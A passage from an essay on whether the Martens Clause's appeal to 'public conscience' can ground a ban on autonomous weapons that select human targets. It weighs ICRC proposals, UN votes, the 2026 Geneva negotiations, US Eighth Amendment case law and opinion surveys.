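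A more sensible test is whether the rules settle the point in dispute. The front-line drone breaks none of the three rules, but none of them expressly addresses whether a machine may choose which fighter dies. An opponent can say that the law permits whatever it leaves open. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause blocks that inference, so on this meaning the gap objection succeeds only if the opponent has already won the argument about the clause's legal force.

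The existing rules, properly read, may also require a human to decide. The ICRC argues that they "presuppose context-specific human judgement" and that people cannot delegate this judgement to machine processes. If so, there is no gap in the law, and the campaigners don't need the clause. But the ICRC also holds that a human always makes the decision to launch, and it requires that person to assess all the possible strikes. A commander might manage that if he knew that only enemy fighters would be in one trench for the next ten minutes. The ICRC doubts that such cases are realistic, because a fighter can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds. Outcome parity assumes that the machine would handle such changes as well as a soldier. Existing law therefore leaves open only a fairly narrow case, a lawful killing in which a person approved the conditions and a machine picked the victim.

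The ICRC (2021) acknowledged that some states think national measures are enough. The main such measure is the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Protocol I. A state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and, for an autonomous weapon, has to understand what would trigger a strike. If the software keeps learning in a way that changes how the weapon selects targets, the state must review the weapon again. The ICRC thinks rigorous reviews would already impose many of the limits it wants.

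Reviews can't fill a gap in the law, though, because the reviewer applies existing law. If no rule forbids machines from choosing their victims, an honest reviewer will approve a drone that is accurate and predictable. The reviewer could refuse only by treating the Martens Clause as a rule. There is a decent argument for this, because Article 36 requires a check against the whole Protocol and the clause is in the Protocol's first article. But a government that reads the clause as a reminder of custom would find nothing in it to apply. Each state also reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the results, so outsiders may never learn how it read the clause.

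### Four complaints about vagueness

Even if there is a gap, "public conscience" is an unusually open-ended standard for filling it. People who call the clause too vague may mean any of four complaints, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

Critics who call the clause vague may mean that nobody has agreed on what its words require. Human Rights Watch concedes that the clause does not define them. The best reply is that armies and courts already work with open standards. The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a figure, and the usual test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. The ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering includes no scale for measuring suffering. Vague standards can also have clear cases. Leveling an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry would be excessive, even though nobody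 can say exactly where excess begins.

But those standards, unlike public conscience, specify what to weigh. Proportionality requires a commander to compare expected civilian harm with military advantage, and the rule on unnecessary suffering compares an injury with its military purpose. Two officers can disagree about the result while agreeing on what they are weighing. A judge who consults public conscience knows roughly where to look, but not what should count for or against a weapon. The complaint about vagueness is therefore quite strong against using conscience as a free-standing prohibition, but weaker against using it to interpret a rule that already specifies what to weigh, such as the one on unnecessary suffering.

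Another objection is that nobody has the authority to say what public conscience requires. Human Rights Watch names its sources of evidence but doesn't say who decides when they conflict. Much of IHL has the same problem. Commanders are the first to apply proportionality, often in a hurry, and a tribunal may examine their decision years later or never. The International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons only because the General Assembly asked it to. If the lack of a regular judge disqualified the clause, it would disqualify much of IHL too. But a commander usually knows more than anyone else about the attack in question, while no officer or judge has special knowledge of what humanity finds intolerable. States could get around this by deciding the matter together in a treaty.

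Vagueness matters most when someone may go to prison. It would be unfair to convict a drone operator of breaking a rule that nobody could have identified beforehand. People can know that a practice is controversial without knowing that it is illegal, so campaigners cannot meet this objection just by pointing out that states have been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014. A better reply is that a weapon can be unlawful without everyone who uses it being a criminal. States have made this distinction for other open standards. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the civilian harm is "clearly" excessive. Using a weapon that causes unnecessary suffering is a crime under that heading only if the weapon is subject to a comprehensive prohibition and an annex to the statute lists it. Public conscience could likewise influence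 which weapons states give up, while prosecutors relied on precise rules. The drawback is that the clause could not be used to punish anyone.

The remaining objection is that a vague standard suits powerful states. A government could invoke public conscience against its rival's drones while exempting its own. The clause's history somewhat supports this suspicion. In a footnote, Human Rights Watch cites the legal scholar Rotem Giladi, who regards Martens's response to Belgium in 1899 as "power politics veiled by humanitarian rhetoric" in the service of an expanding Russian empire. The original text also based custom on the practice of "civilized nations", a phrase that excluded much of the world in 1899.

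However, powerful states also benefit from precise rules, because they can refuse to sign them. The ICRC blames the survival of anti-personnel mines partly on military powers that will not give them up before their potential adversaries do. A small state can at least cite the clause against a government that has not signed such rules. The risk of selective use is therefore a reason to distrust any one government's account of the public conscience. That risk is greatest if conscience is an independent source of law, because a government could then declare a rival's weapon illegal without pointing to any specific rule the rival had accepted.

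### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners' favourite precedent is a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it before any army had fielded such a weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists a November 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic devoted to presenting the ban as a model for one on killer robots.

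Appeals to conscience accompanied the ban on blinding weapons. At a 1991 meeting, the ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that states may restrict a weapon for reasons of policy and should take the criteria in the Martens Clause into account. Several speakers at the ICRC's meetings called blinding weapons "socially unacceptable". The ICRC also ran a publicity campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch, which collected this evidence, also cites a European Parliament resolution condemning deliberate blinding in the language of the clause. But the Parliament passed it in December 1995 to urge states to ratify the protocol they had already adopted, so it cannot have helped bring about the ban.

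The ban on blinding lasers also has other explanations. The ICRC groups it with bans that rest on the rule against unnecessary suffering, which states had accepted since the nineteenth century. Armies also gave up little, because they had no tactics that relied on blinding lasers and they kept the lasers they wanted for use against equipment. The protocol does not forbid blinding that is a side effect of a laser's legitimate military use. These influences are difficult to separate, because permanent blinding offends the conscience for much the same reason that it breaks the rule on suffering. Most likely, revulsion made governments willing to negotiate, and having little to give up made it easy for them to agree.

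Even if conscience was the main reason states made a rule against the lasers, that is no evidence that the clause already prohibited them. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2018 statement in which the ICRC leaves the clause's legal status open but says that humanity and public conscience "have driven the evolution of international law on weapons". States did not need the clause to make rules on these grounds. In 1868, thirty-one years before Martens read out his declaration, they renounced certain exploding bullets as contrary to the laws of humanity.

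The comparison between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons holds reasonably well for the procedure, since states could use the same convention and act before the weapons are common. It holds less well for the objection itself. A blinding laser causes a distinctive injury, whereas the fighter killed by the drone dies just as he would from a soldier's shot. The rule on unnecessary suffering therefore does not help him, and a photograph of his body could not show what was wrong with the way he was killed.

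Autonomous weapons are also more useful to armies. The ICRC's list of their claimed military benefits includes that they can keep attacking when the enemy jams their communications, and that a few people can deploy many of them. Human Rights Watch argues that their greater impact makes a ban more urgent. That may be true, but it also gives governments more to lose by agreeing to one. A ban would also be easier to evade. The ICRC warns that a remote-controlled weapon may need only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine to start attacking by itself. It may also be too late to ban autonomous weapons before their first use. In 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use against people except landmines, but that was before the reported attack near Bakhmut.

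Landmines work more like autonomous weapons than lasers do, because a person's presence or contact sets them off without any further human decision. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. After a great many people had died, most states decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines completely in 1997, because a child could set them off as easily as a soldier. The laser ban was a response to the injury and the mine ban to indiscriminate killing, so neither is a precedent for banning a weapon because a machine made the decision.

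### The rules the ICRC proposes

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to adopt two prohibitions and a set of restrictions. It gives its grounds mainly in its 2021 position and its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, and most of them have nothing to do with public conscience.

| Proposed rule | Main ground | Does it need an appeal to conscience? |
|---|---|---|
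| Ban weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain | IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons | No |
| Ban weapons that target people | High risk of unlawful killings; ethically unacceptable | Yes, if the weapon breaks the law no more often than soldiers do |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Other objects can become civilian again before the strike | No |
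| Limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and keep the weapons away from civilians | The user must be able to judge in advance whether the strikes would be lawful | No |
| Let a person supervise the weapon and switch it off where feasible | Attackers must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | No |

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defines the ban on targeting people to cover any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any weapon whose target profile (the set of sensor readings it looks for) represents people.

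The legal ground for this ban is substantial. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC points out that states don't even agree on how to surrender, since some treat a white flag as a surrender and others only as a request to talk. But if a machine could interpret these situations as well as soldiers do, the legal ground would lose most of its force. The ban would then rest mainly on the ethical ground, which the ICRC describes as "reflected in public conscience and in the principles of humanity". The ICRC doesn't give that reason for the ban on unpredictable weapons.

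States could adopt either ban by treaty without relying on the Martens Clause. The ICRC suggests putting the clause in the preamble, as a link between ethics and IHL. Someone would need to rely on the clause only to argue that it is already illegal to let a machine target people, even if the machine makes no more mistakes than a soldier.

The proposed ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons depends most on conscience, and it has also had the most trouble in the negotiations. The draft that government experts considered in August 2026 prohibited weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and it required human judgement and control, but it did not ban targeting people. The ICRC asked the experts to add that ban, citing the risk of unlawful killings, the danger that police forces would adopt the weapons, and their likely spread to criminals and terrorists. It did not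 mention the Martens Clause. On 3 December, after the November review conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged states to revisit the ban urgently.

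## What would count as evidence of public conscience?

Anyone who claims that public conscience condemns letting machines decide who dies needs a way to find out what that conscience is. People have cited opinion polls, the views of experts and religious leaders, government positions, and the results of long public argument. These sources can disagree, and even when they agree, they may address a different question from the one raised by the front-line drone, which killed lawfully but chose its victim itself.

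### Polls

In a 2017 post on the ICRC blog, Rob Sparrow accepted that most surveys found people deeply disturbed by autonomous weapons, but he doubted that polls could reveal the public conscience. The relevant public is everyone in the world, and nobody has a reliable way to find out what most of the world thinks about anything. Answers change with the wording of the question, and too few people know enough about the weapons for their answers to carry much weight. Opinion can also shift quickly, so if it determined the law, nobody could be sure what the law was at a given moment.

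Some of these objections have weakened since 2017. The weapons were mostly hypothetical then, but people who follow the war in Ukraine have now seen film of drones hunting soldiers. Pollsters can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to different parts of a sample. They can also repeat a poll over several years to see whether the answer lasts. Opinion can change, which is a good reason not to treat a single poll as law but a weaker reason to ignore polls as evidence.

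The wording of a survey still matters a great deal. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Someone could support such a treaty without objecting to the front-line drone.

Sparrow's main objection is that even a perfect poll only adds up opinions. He calls the total "the conscience of the public" and reserves "the public conscience" for what people conclude after arguing the matter through and giving each other reasons.

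### Experts, churches and companies

Sparrow also considered deferring to judges, community leaders and professors. He thought counting expert opinions had many of the same faults as counting anyone else's. People with a claim to expertise on new weapons also tend to be citizens of the powerful countries developing them, and are often close to the armed forces.

Campaigners cite a different group of authorities. In a 2025 statement to a United Nations committee, Stop Killer Robots invoked the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC, along with thousands of technology experts, Nobel laureates and faith leaders. Most of these people probably have no stake in selling weapons. But people who sign open letters select themselves, and nobody counts the experts who declined to sign. Technical expertise also mainly concerns how well a system works. A computer scientist may know better than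 most people whether a drone can recognise a surrender, but has no special authority on whether a drone that can do so should be allowed to kill.

A religious leader's statement does not show what followers believe, although religious leaders claim moral authority and churches have argued about the ethics of war for centuries. An Associated Press report on the Geneva talks mentions Pope Leo XIV among those urging quick action on AI weapons. But a pope's role is to teach Catholics what to think, and they don't always agree. Many use contraception despite the Church's teaching against it. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians, but Christian armies went on using both.

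These authorities also give different reasons. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, objected on principle, telling the Security Council that humans "must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions". The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was concerned about consequences. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he called for a treaty because the technology is developing fast and could soon be widely accessible.

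AI companies can do more than sign letters, because they can refuse to supply the technology. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) recounts that the department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, and that Anthropic sued.

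Anthropic's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability, so campaigners would be wrong to cite this as a company sacrificing business because it thinks machines should never decide to kill. According to a press report that Abiri quotes, Anthropic "didn't believe it was ready" to power weapons with no humans making the targeting and firing decisions. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote more explicitly in a statement that month that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them, and that Anthropic had offered to help make it more reliable. Someone who thought it wrong in principle for machines to choose whom to kill would be unlikely to make that offer. Outcome parity would remove most of this objection. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was closer to one of principle, since he called it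 incompatible with democratic values.

Abiri adds that American forces kept using Claude during the dispute, including to help identify targets in Iran. He concludes that such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". His point about who should decide also applies to evidence. Anthropic's willingness to lose government business is good evidence that its leaders were sincere, but very little evidence of what anyone else believes.

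Another reason letters from employees are hard to interpret is that people with different objections can sign the same letter. In 2018 several thousand Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. A pacifist who would object just as much to a soldier firing the shot could have signed that letter. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to refuse the two uses Anthropic had refused. Some of them may have objected on principle and others because the systems make mistakes.

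### Votes at the United Nations

Governments are a more promising source, because nearly all of them take part and their positions are on the record. The value of their votes as evidence depends on what public conscience is. In his 2000 article on the clause, Theodor Meron described public conscience both as public opinion that influences governments and helps new law develop, and as a reflection of *opinio juris*, the belief of states about what the law requires. Official votes can be fairly direct evidence of what states believe, but they are evidence of public opinion only to the extent that governments listen to their people.

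The General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in December 2023, passing a resolution by 152 votes to 4. A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

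As Computer Weekly explains, General Assembly resolutions express an opinion or an intention and do not bind anyone. That makes them weak as law, but an expression of opinion is useful to someone looking for a shared judgement.

Small changes in the vote totals mean little. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the committee's result in November 2025, less than a month before the full Assembly passed the resolution with 164 votes. The eight additional votes are more likely to reflect differences in attendance than governments reconsidering the ethics of killing in that time. The United States changed its position more significantly, voting for the 2024 resolution and against the 2026 one. A new administration had taken office in between, and there is no reason to think Americans' moral convictions reversed along with the vote.

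The resolutions also proposed rather little, and none would have banned a weapon. The 2024 resolution created a forum for discussion. In 2025 the Assembly called on the experts in Geneva to finish drafting possible elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. In 2026 the committee called for states to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The concerns that Stop Killer Robots quotes from the 2025 text include an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. A government could share all those concerns without objecting to a machine choosing which enemy fighter to kill.

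A vote can also understate agreement. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those opposed. Yet in 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They seem to have voted against a principle they accept, perhaps because they disliked other parts of the resolution.

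Support for rules on autonomous weapons falls as the proposals become more specific. There were 163 votes for negotiations, but Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports only 98 states in support of a binding instrument halfway through the November review conference. Jurist notes that even this count includes states that were merely open to negotiating. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later, more than 70 states accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

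These figures measure different things, and a government may want a treaty but dislike a particular draft. The support is real and it grew, but campaigners would be wrong to present 163, the number of states that wanted talks, as the number that condemn delegating killing.

### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a chance to turn that support into a negotiation when they met in Geneva. In September they had agreed a text defining the weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed negotiating a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a draft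 in 2027.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official whom Deen quotes, says the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak and that delegates met informally all week. A clear majority still backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the plan failed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates binding rules, but the account of the wording is specific. By Thursday evening the draft contained weaker alternatives to its main terms, including "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".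 An instrument need not be binding, so this wording no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

This wording became the experts' mandate for 2027 and 2028. The Associated Press reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short.

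The final wording is poor evidence of what anyone thought. The majority accepted weaker words because Russia could veto stronger ones, and nobody is reported to have changed their mind about autonomous weapons between two o'clock and half past three. The positions that states took earlier in the week, before they began bargaining, are better evidence.

The opponents' reasons matter too. Russia contended that existing law is enough, and had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to Jurist. Neither that argument nor the American preference for voluntary norms is a defence of letting a machine decide who dies. But the United States had made a moral argument in a 2018 paper to the same forum, which suggested that autonomy could make weapons more precise and spare civilians. A serious account of public conscience has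 to include that argument, even if it comes from a government that wants the weapons.

### Does a majority without the military powers count?

The absence of the leading military powers is a serious problem under customary law. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice held that the practice supporting a new customary rule should include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". Countries that build autonomous weapons can make a good case that a ban on these weapons would specially affect them.

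If public conscience is a moral judgement, their claim is much weaker. Owning a weapon gives a government no special insight into whether using it is wrong, but does give it a motive to decide that it isn't. The five states that voted no in October 2026 also contain only about one in fifteen of the world's people, but this figure should not carry much weight. The North Korean government does not consult North Koreans about its votes, and some governments in the majority consult their people little more.

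The majority is also weaker evidence because many of its members had no plans to buy autonomous weapons, so they gave up nothing by condemning them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had all joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and all five decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Whether or not they were right to leave, they abandoned their commitment when they feared invasion. Countries that vote against autonomous weapons while they feel safe may also change their position if they feel threatened.

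A treaty would be better evidence than a vote, because its members give something up. Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the convention and make their own agreement if the next two years produce nothing. He compares this to the "Oslo Process", in which states negotiated a ban on cluster munitions outside the usual forum. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017. Campaigners can cite that treaty as proof of a widespread conviction, and the nuclear powers can reply that it doesn't bind them.

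A shared conscience need not be unanimous. If most of the world reached a moral judgement for good reasons, it could still be shared despite objections from a few governments with an obvious interest in rejecting it. With autonomous weapons, the bigger problem is identifying what the shared judgement is. Most governments agree that these weapons need rules, but their votes do not show that they would object to a machine that killed only lawful targets.

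### What deliberation adds

For Sparrow, the public conscience is whatever people conclude through public discussion, so long as anyone can join in and the discussion takes place at many levels and among as many people as possible. Sparrow borrows this idea of public deliberation from theorists of democracy. People who want to persuade strangers have to offer reasons those strangers could accept, which pushes them away from narrow self-interest and towards the common good. The more perspectives the discussion includes, the more confident anyone can be that its conclusion rests on reasons.

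On this deliberative account, expert opinion often deserves extra weight because experts have usually spent longer considering objections, but they should not have the last word because their interests can distort the argument. Polls and votes still matter on this account, but only as partial reports on a discussion.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, reached a similar view in a 2016 chapter on the Martens Clause. He thought conscience had a moral character that mere opinion lacks, and that a society works out its conscience through public discussion, scholarship, art, private reflection and collective action. He connected this with *jus nascendi*, law that is being born. His account includes much that a survey would miss, such as a novel that changes how people think about war, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows how to weigh a novel against a vote in the General Assembly.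 If public conscience is instead a reflection of *opinio juris*, as Meron partly suggests, lawyers have familiar ways of looking for it, though they may find the views of foreign ministries rather than those of the public.

It is harder to say whether deliberation can ever reach a conclusion. Sparrow does not offer one; he has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons would violate combatants' human rights, but he treats his arguments as a small contribution to a discussion that must include people around the world. Nobody is responsible for deciding when that discussion is over, and anyone who dislikes where it is heading can always object, correctly, that it has not included enough people.

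Still, some moral debates do end. Governments and philosophers once defended slavery in public, and no government does so now. It is reasonably easy to tell that this debate ended, even without a formal declaration, because people with opposed interests came to agree, the best arguments for slavery stopped persuading anyone, and the agreement lasted. The debate on autonomous weapons has not reached that point. The governments with the most to lose from a ban still resist it, and the public has seldom had to consider a machine that kills only people a soldier could lawfully have killed.

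A smaller group can deliberate faster. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing evidence about abortion. Most recommended lifting the constitutional ban, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An international version is also possible. In 2021, organisers of a "Global Assembly" on climate change chose 100 people by lottery from around the world. Such a group cannot speak for everyone, but it could show what views people tend to reach after an informed discussion.

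In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. The resulting principles overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic had written itself. Abiri takes this as evidence that democratic input would change the rules for AI. The exercise was not about weapons and included only Americans, but it is a reason to doubt that thoughtful insiders can work out what the public would say without asking.

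### How American courts look for "standards of decency"

The US Supreme Court has spent decades on a similar problem in interpreting the Constitution's Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the amendment's meaning depends on "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society", so judges who apply that test have to find out what those standards are.

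American judges have relied mostly on statutes and jury decisions to assess whether the public accepts a punishment. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states were then applying it. By 1976 at least 35 states had passed new death penalty laws, and more than 460 people were under sentence of death. In *Gregg v. Georgia*, the leading opinion took this as strong evidence that Americans still accepted the punishment. A year later, in *Coker v. Georgia*, the Court held that execution for the rape of an adult woman was unconstitutional. Georgia was the only state that still allowed it, and juries there had declined to impose it in at least nine cases out of ten.

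Jury verdicts are unusually good evidence of public conscience because jurors have heard both sides and discussed the case, and their decision may lead to someone's death. The debate on autonomous weapons has no evidence quite like this.

The Court has been warier of polls. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989) a prisoner's lawyers cited surveys showing opposition to the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied that this sentiment might eventually be expressed in legislation, which the Court could rely on. At the time only two states with the death penalty had banned such executions. By 2002 eighteen had, and the Court forbade them in *Atkins v. Virginia*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, gave more weight to the consistent direction of change than to the number of states. In a footnote he also cited professional associations, religious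 groups, foreign opinion and polls.

That footnote contains most of the kinds of evidence that campaigners against autonomous weapons use, and the dissenters attacked all of it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wanted to count only statutes and jury verdicts. He complained that the Court knew too little about how the pollsters had chosen their samples and worded their questions. Justice Antonin Scalia called the footnote the Court's "Most Feeble Effort to fabricate" a national consensus. He pointed out that the eighteen states were fewer than half of the 38 that had the death penalty. The dissenters also suspected that the majority's own moral views had decided the case. The majority partly invited this suspicion by saying that its own judgement also counted.

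Judges have also disagreed about how to count states. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the majority found that 30 states rejected the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, including 12 that had no death penalty. Scalia thought those 12 had expressed no view on whether young offenders needed an exception, and compared counting them to asking the Amish about electric cars. The obvious reply is that a state with no death penalty objects to executing anyone, including young offenders.

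The same dispute arises over votes on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in the 1940s, has prominently supported a treaty. A country that rejected all killing in war would certainly reject killing by machine, so its vote would not show whether the machine is worse than the soldier, which is the question the case of the front-line drone is meant to isolate. Scalia's objection is therefore stronger here than in *Roper*.

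Even a count of statutes can be wrong. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Court found a consensus against executing people for raping a child, but overlooked a law Congress had passed two years earlier that allowed that punishment in military cases. When the mistake came to light, the Court declined to reopen the case. American judges also have an easier task than anyone applying the Martens Clause, because they are looking at one country with fifty comparable legislatures and have the authority to settle the matter.

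### Would an informed public think differently?

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that polls in favour of the death penalty did not settle whether it was acceptable. He thought the right question was what people would think if they knew the facts, and he believed that most Americans would then find the penalty immoral. He accepted that facts might not move people who wanted retribution, but he did not regard vengeance as a legitimate reason for the punishment. His view, like the deliberative account, relies on considered judgement. Researchers can also test his prediction that most people would reject the penalty if they were informed about it.

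In a study published in 1976, the social scientists Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar gave residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, essays about the death penalty and compared their opinions before and after reading them. Support fell among people who had read evidence about whether the penalty deters crime, but it fell less among those who believed in retribution. Marshall cited the study in his dissent in *Gregg*.

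Later work was less encouraging for him. The criminologist Robert Bohm and his colleagues followed students who took a whole course on the death penalty. Support had dropped by the end of the course, but two or three years later the students' opinions had mostly returned to where they began. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side thought the study that supported its view was better, and both said their original views had grown stronger.

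Marshall was right that information can reduce support for the death penalty, but the experiments suggest that some of the change is temporary, and they do not show that an informed majority would reject the penalty. People who favoured it for retribution had little reason to change their minds when they learned that it did not deter anyone.

The same could happen with autonomous weapons. If people learned that the machines had become very accurate, those who had feared mistakes might drop their objection, while those who think a machine should never choose its victim would have no reason to. An assembly on these weapons could find out how many people are in each group if its members considered the front-line drone specifically and were asked again a few years later.

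## What do surveys show that people object to?

Survey researchers have tried to separate people who fear that autonomous weapons will make mistakes from people who object to letting a machine decide at all. Their results depend heavily on how they word the question. The first serious argument in this field was about whether this effect of wording is a flaw in the surveys or a fact about public opinion.

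### Carpenter, Horowitz and the wording of the question

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans, through the polling firm YouGov, how they felt about autonomous weapons. Respondents answered on a five-point scale and then explained their answers in their own words. About 55% opposed the weapons. In a post on Good Authority, a political science site, Carpenter reported that strong opposition was the most common answer and that people who were unsure tended to favour caution. Serving soldiers and veterans opposed the weapons more than civilians did, but this finding is less reliable because a sample of 1,000 American adults would normally include several dozen veterans and only a handful of people on active duty.

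In their written explanations, supporters mostly said they wanted to protect American troops or keep up with rivals, and hardly any thought the weapons might spare foreign civilians. Most opponents gave moral or humanitarian reasons, and three of the four most common themes in their answers were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One respondent wrote that killing "should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack". Others found the idea creepy or sick. Some worried about hackers or malfunctions, and a very few about a robot uprising. Carpenter took these answers as evidence that the opposition came from conscience rather than hype.

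Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, followed up with an experiment published in 2016. Among respondents who read a neutral question, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among respondents who first read that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say that public opposition meant the weapons violated the Martens Clause.

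Carpenter replied that Horowitz had measured when people depart from their consciences rather than what their consciences require. A respondent who has just read that a weapon is necessary and effective will think about those qualities. In a comment under Horowitz's answer, she compared the prompts to asking about torture after describing a ticking time bomb, and said they asked people to "turn their consciences off" during the survey. She also complained that Horowitz had tested only considerations that favoured the weapons, leaving out civilian deaths and malfunctions.

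Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about these weapons, so their first answers may not be settled opinions, and in real life they would form their opinions while politicians and campaigners argued over the issue. He also did not think any question could be neutral, since a pacifist asked about autonomous weapons will oppose them for being weapons. He added that open-ended questions are limited because people often can't put their moral reactions into words. On bias, he pointed out that some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had left out a version in which they were less effective because Carpenter had already shown that people disliked them, and he wanted to learn how much that dislike would weaken.

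Carpenter is right about the prompt on protecting troops, because a person who accepts a weapon to keep his own side safe may be setting a moral objection aside. But her criticism doesn't apply to every prompt. People who accept an autonomous weapon because it would kill fewer civilians have changed their minds for a moral reason, one central to humanitarian law. Her own data are consistent with this, because "civilians" was among the most common themes in the opponents' answers, and a better machine could remove a moral objection made for the sake of civilians.

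### Do most people object?

Polls that ask about autonomous weapons in general terms usually find more opponents than supporters. The largest early poll, Ipsos's *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), asked about weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Of 18,795 respondents, 61% opposed their use in war and 22% supported it. Opposition was 52% in the United States and 54% in Britain. Israelis were split at 41% each, and in India supporters outnumbered opponents by 50% to 37%.

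One of the polls Ipsos ran for Human Rights Watch, released in early 2021, also asked opponents for their reasons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports that 66% of them agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line" and 53% that they would be unaccountable. The paper also cites a survey in which 42% of opponents worried about technical failures. These percentages overlap, so many people evidently had more than one objection, and the polls can't show which objections would remain if the others were resolved.

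Polls of this kind also fail to separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of war. A better method is to ask the same people about several uses of AI and compare their support for each. *Beyond Killer Robots* did this through an online Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three were not lethal: analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

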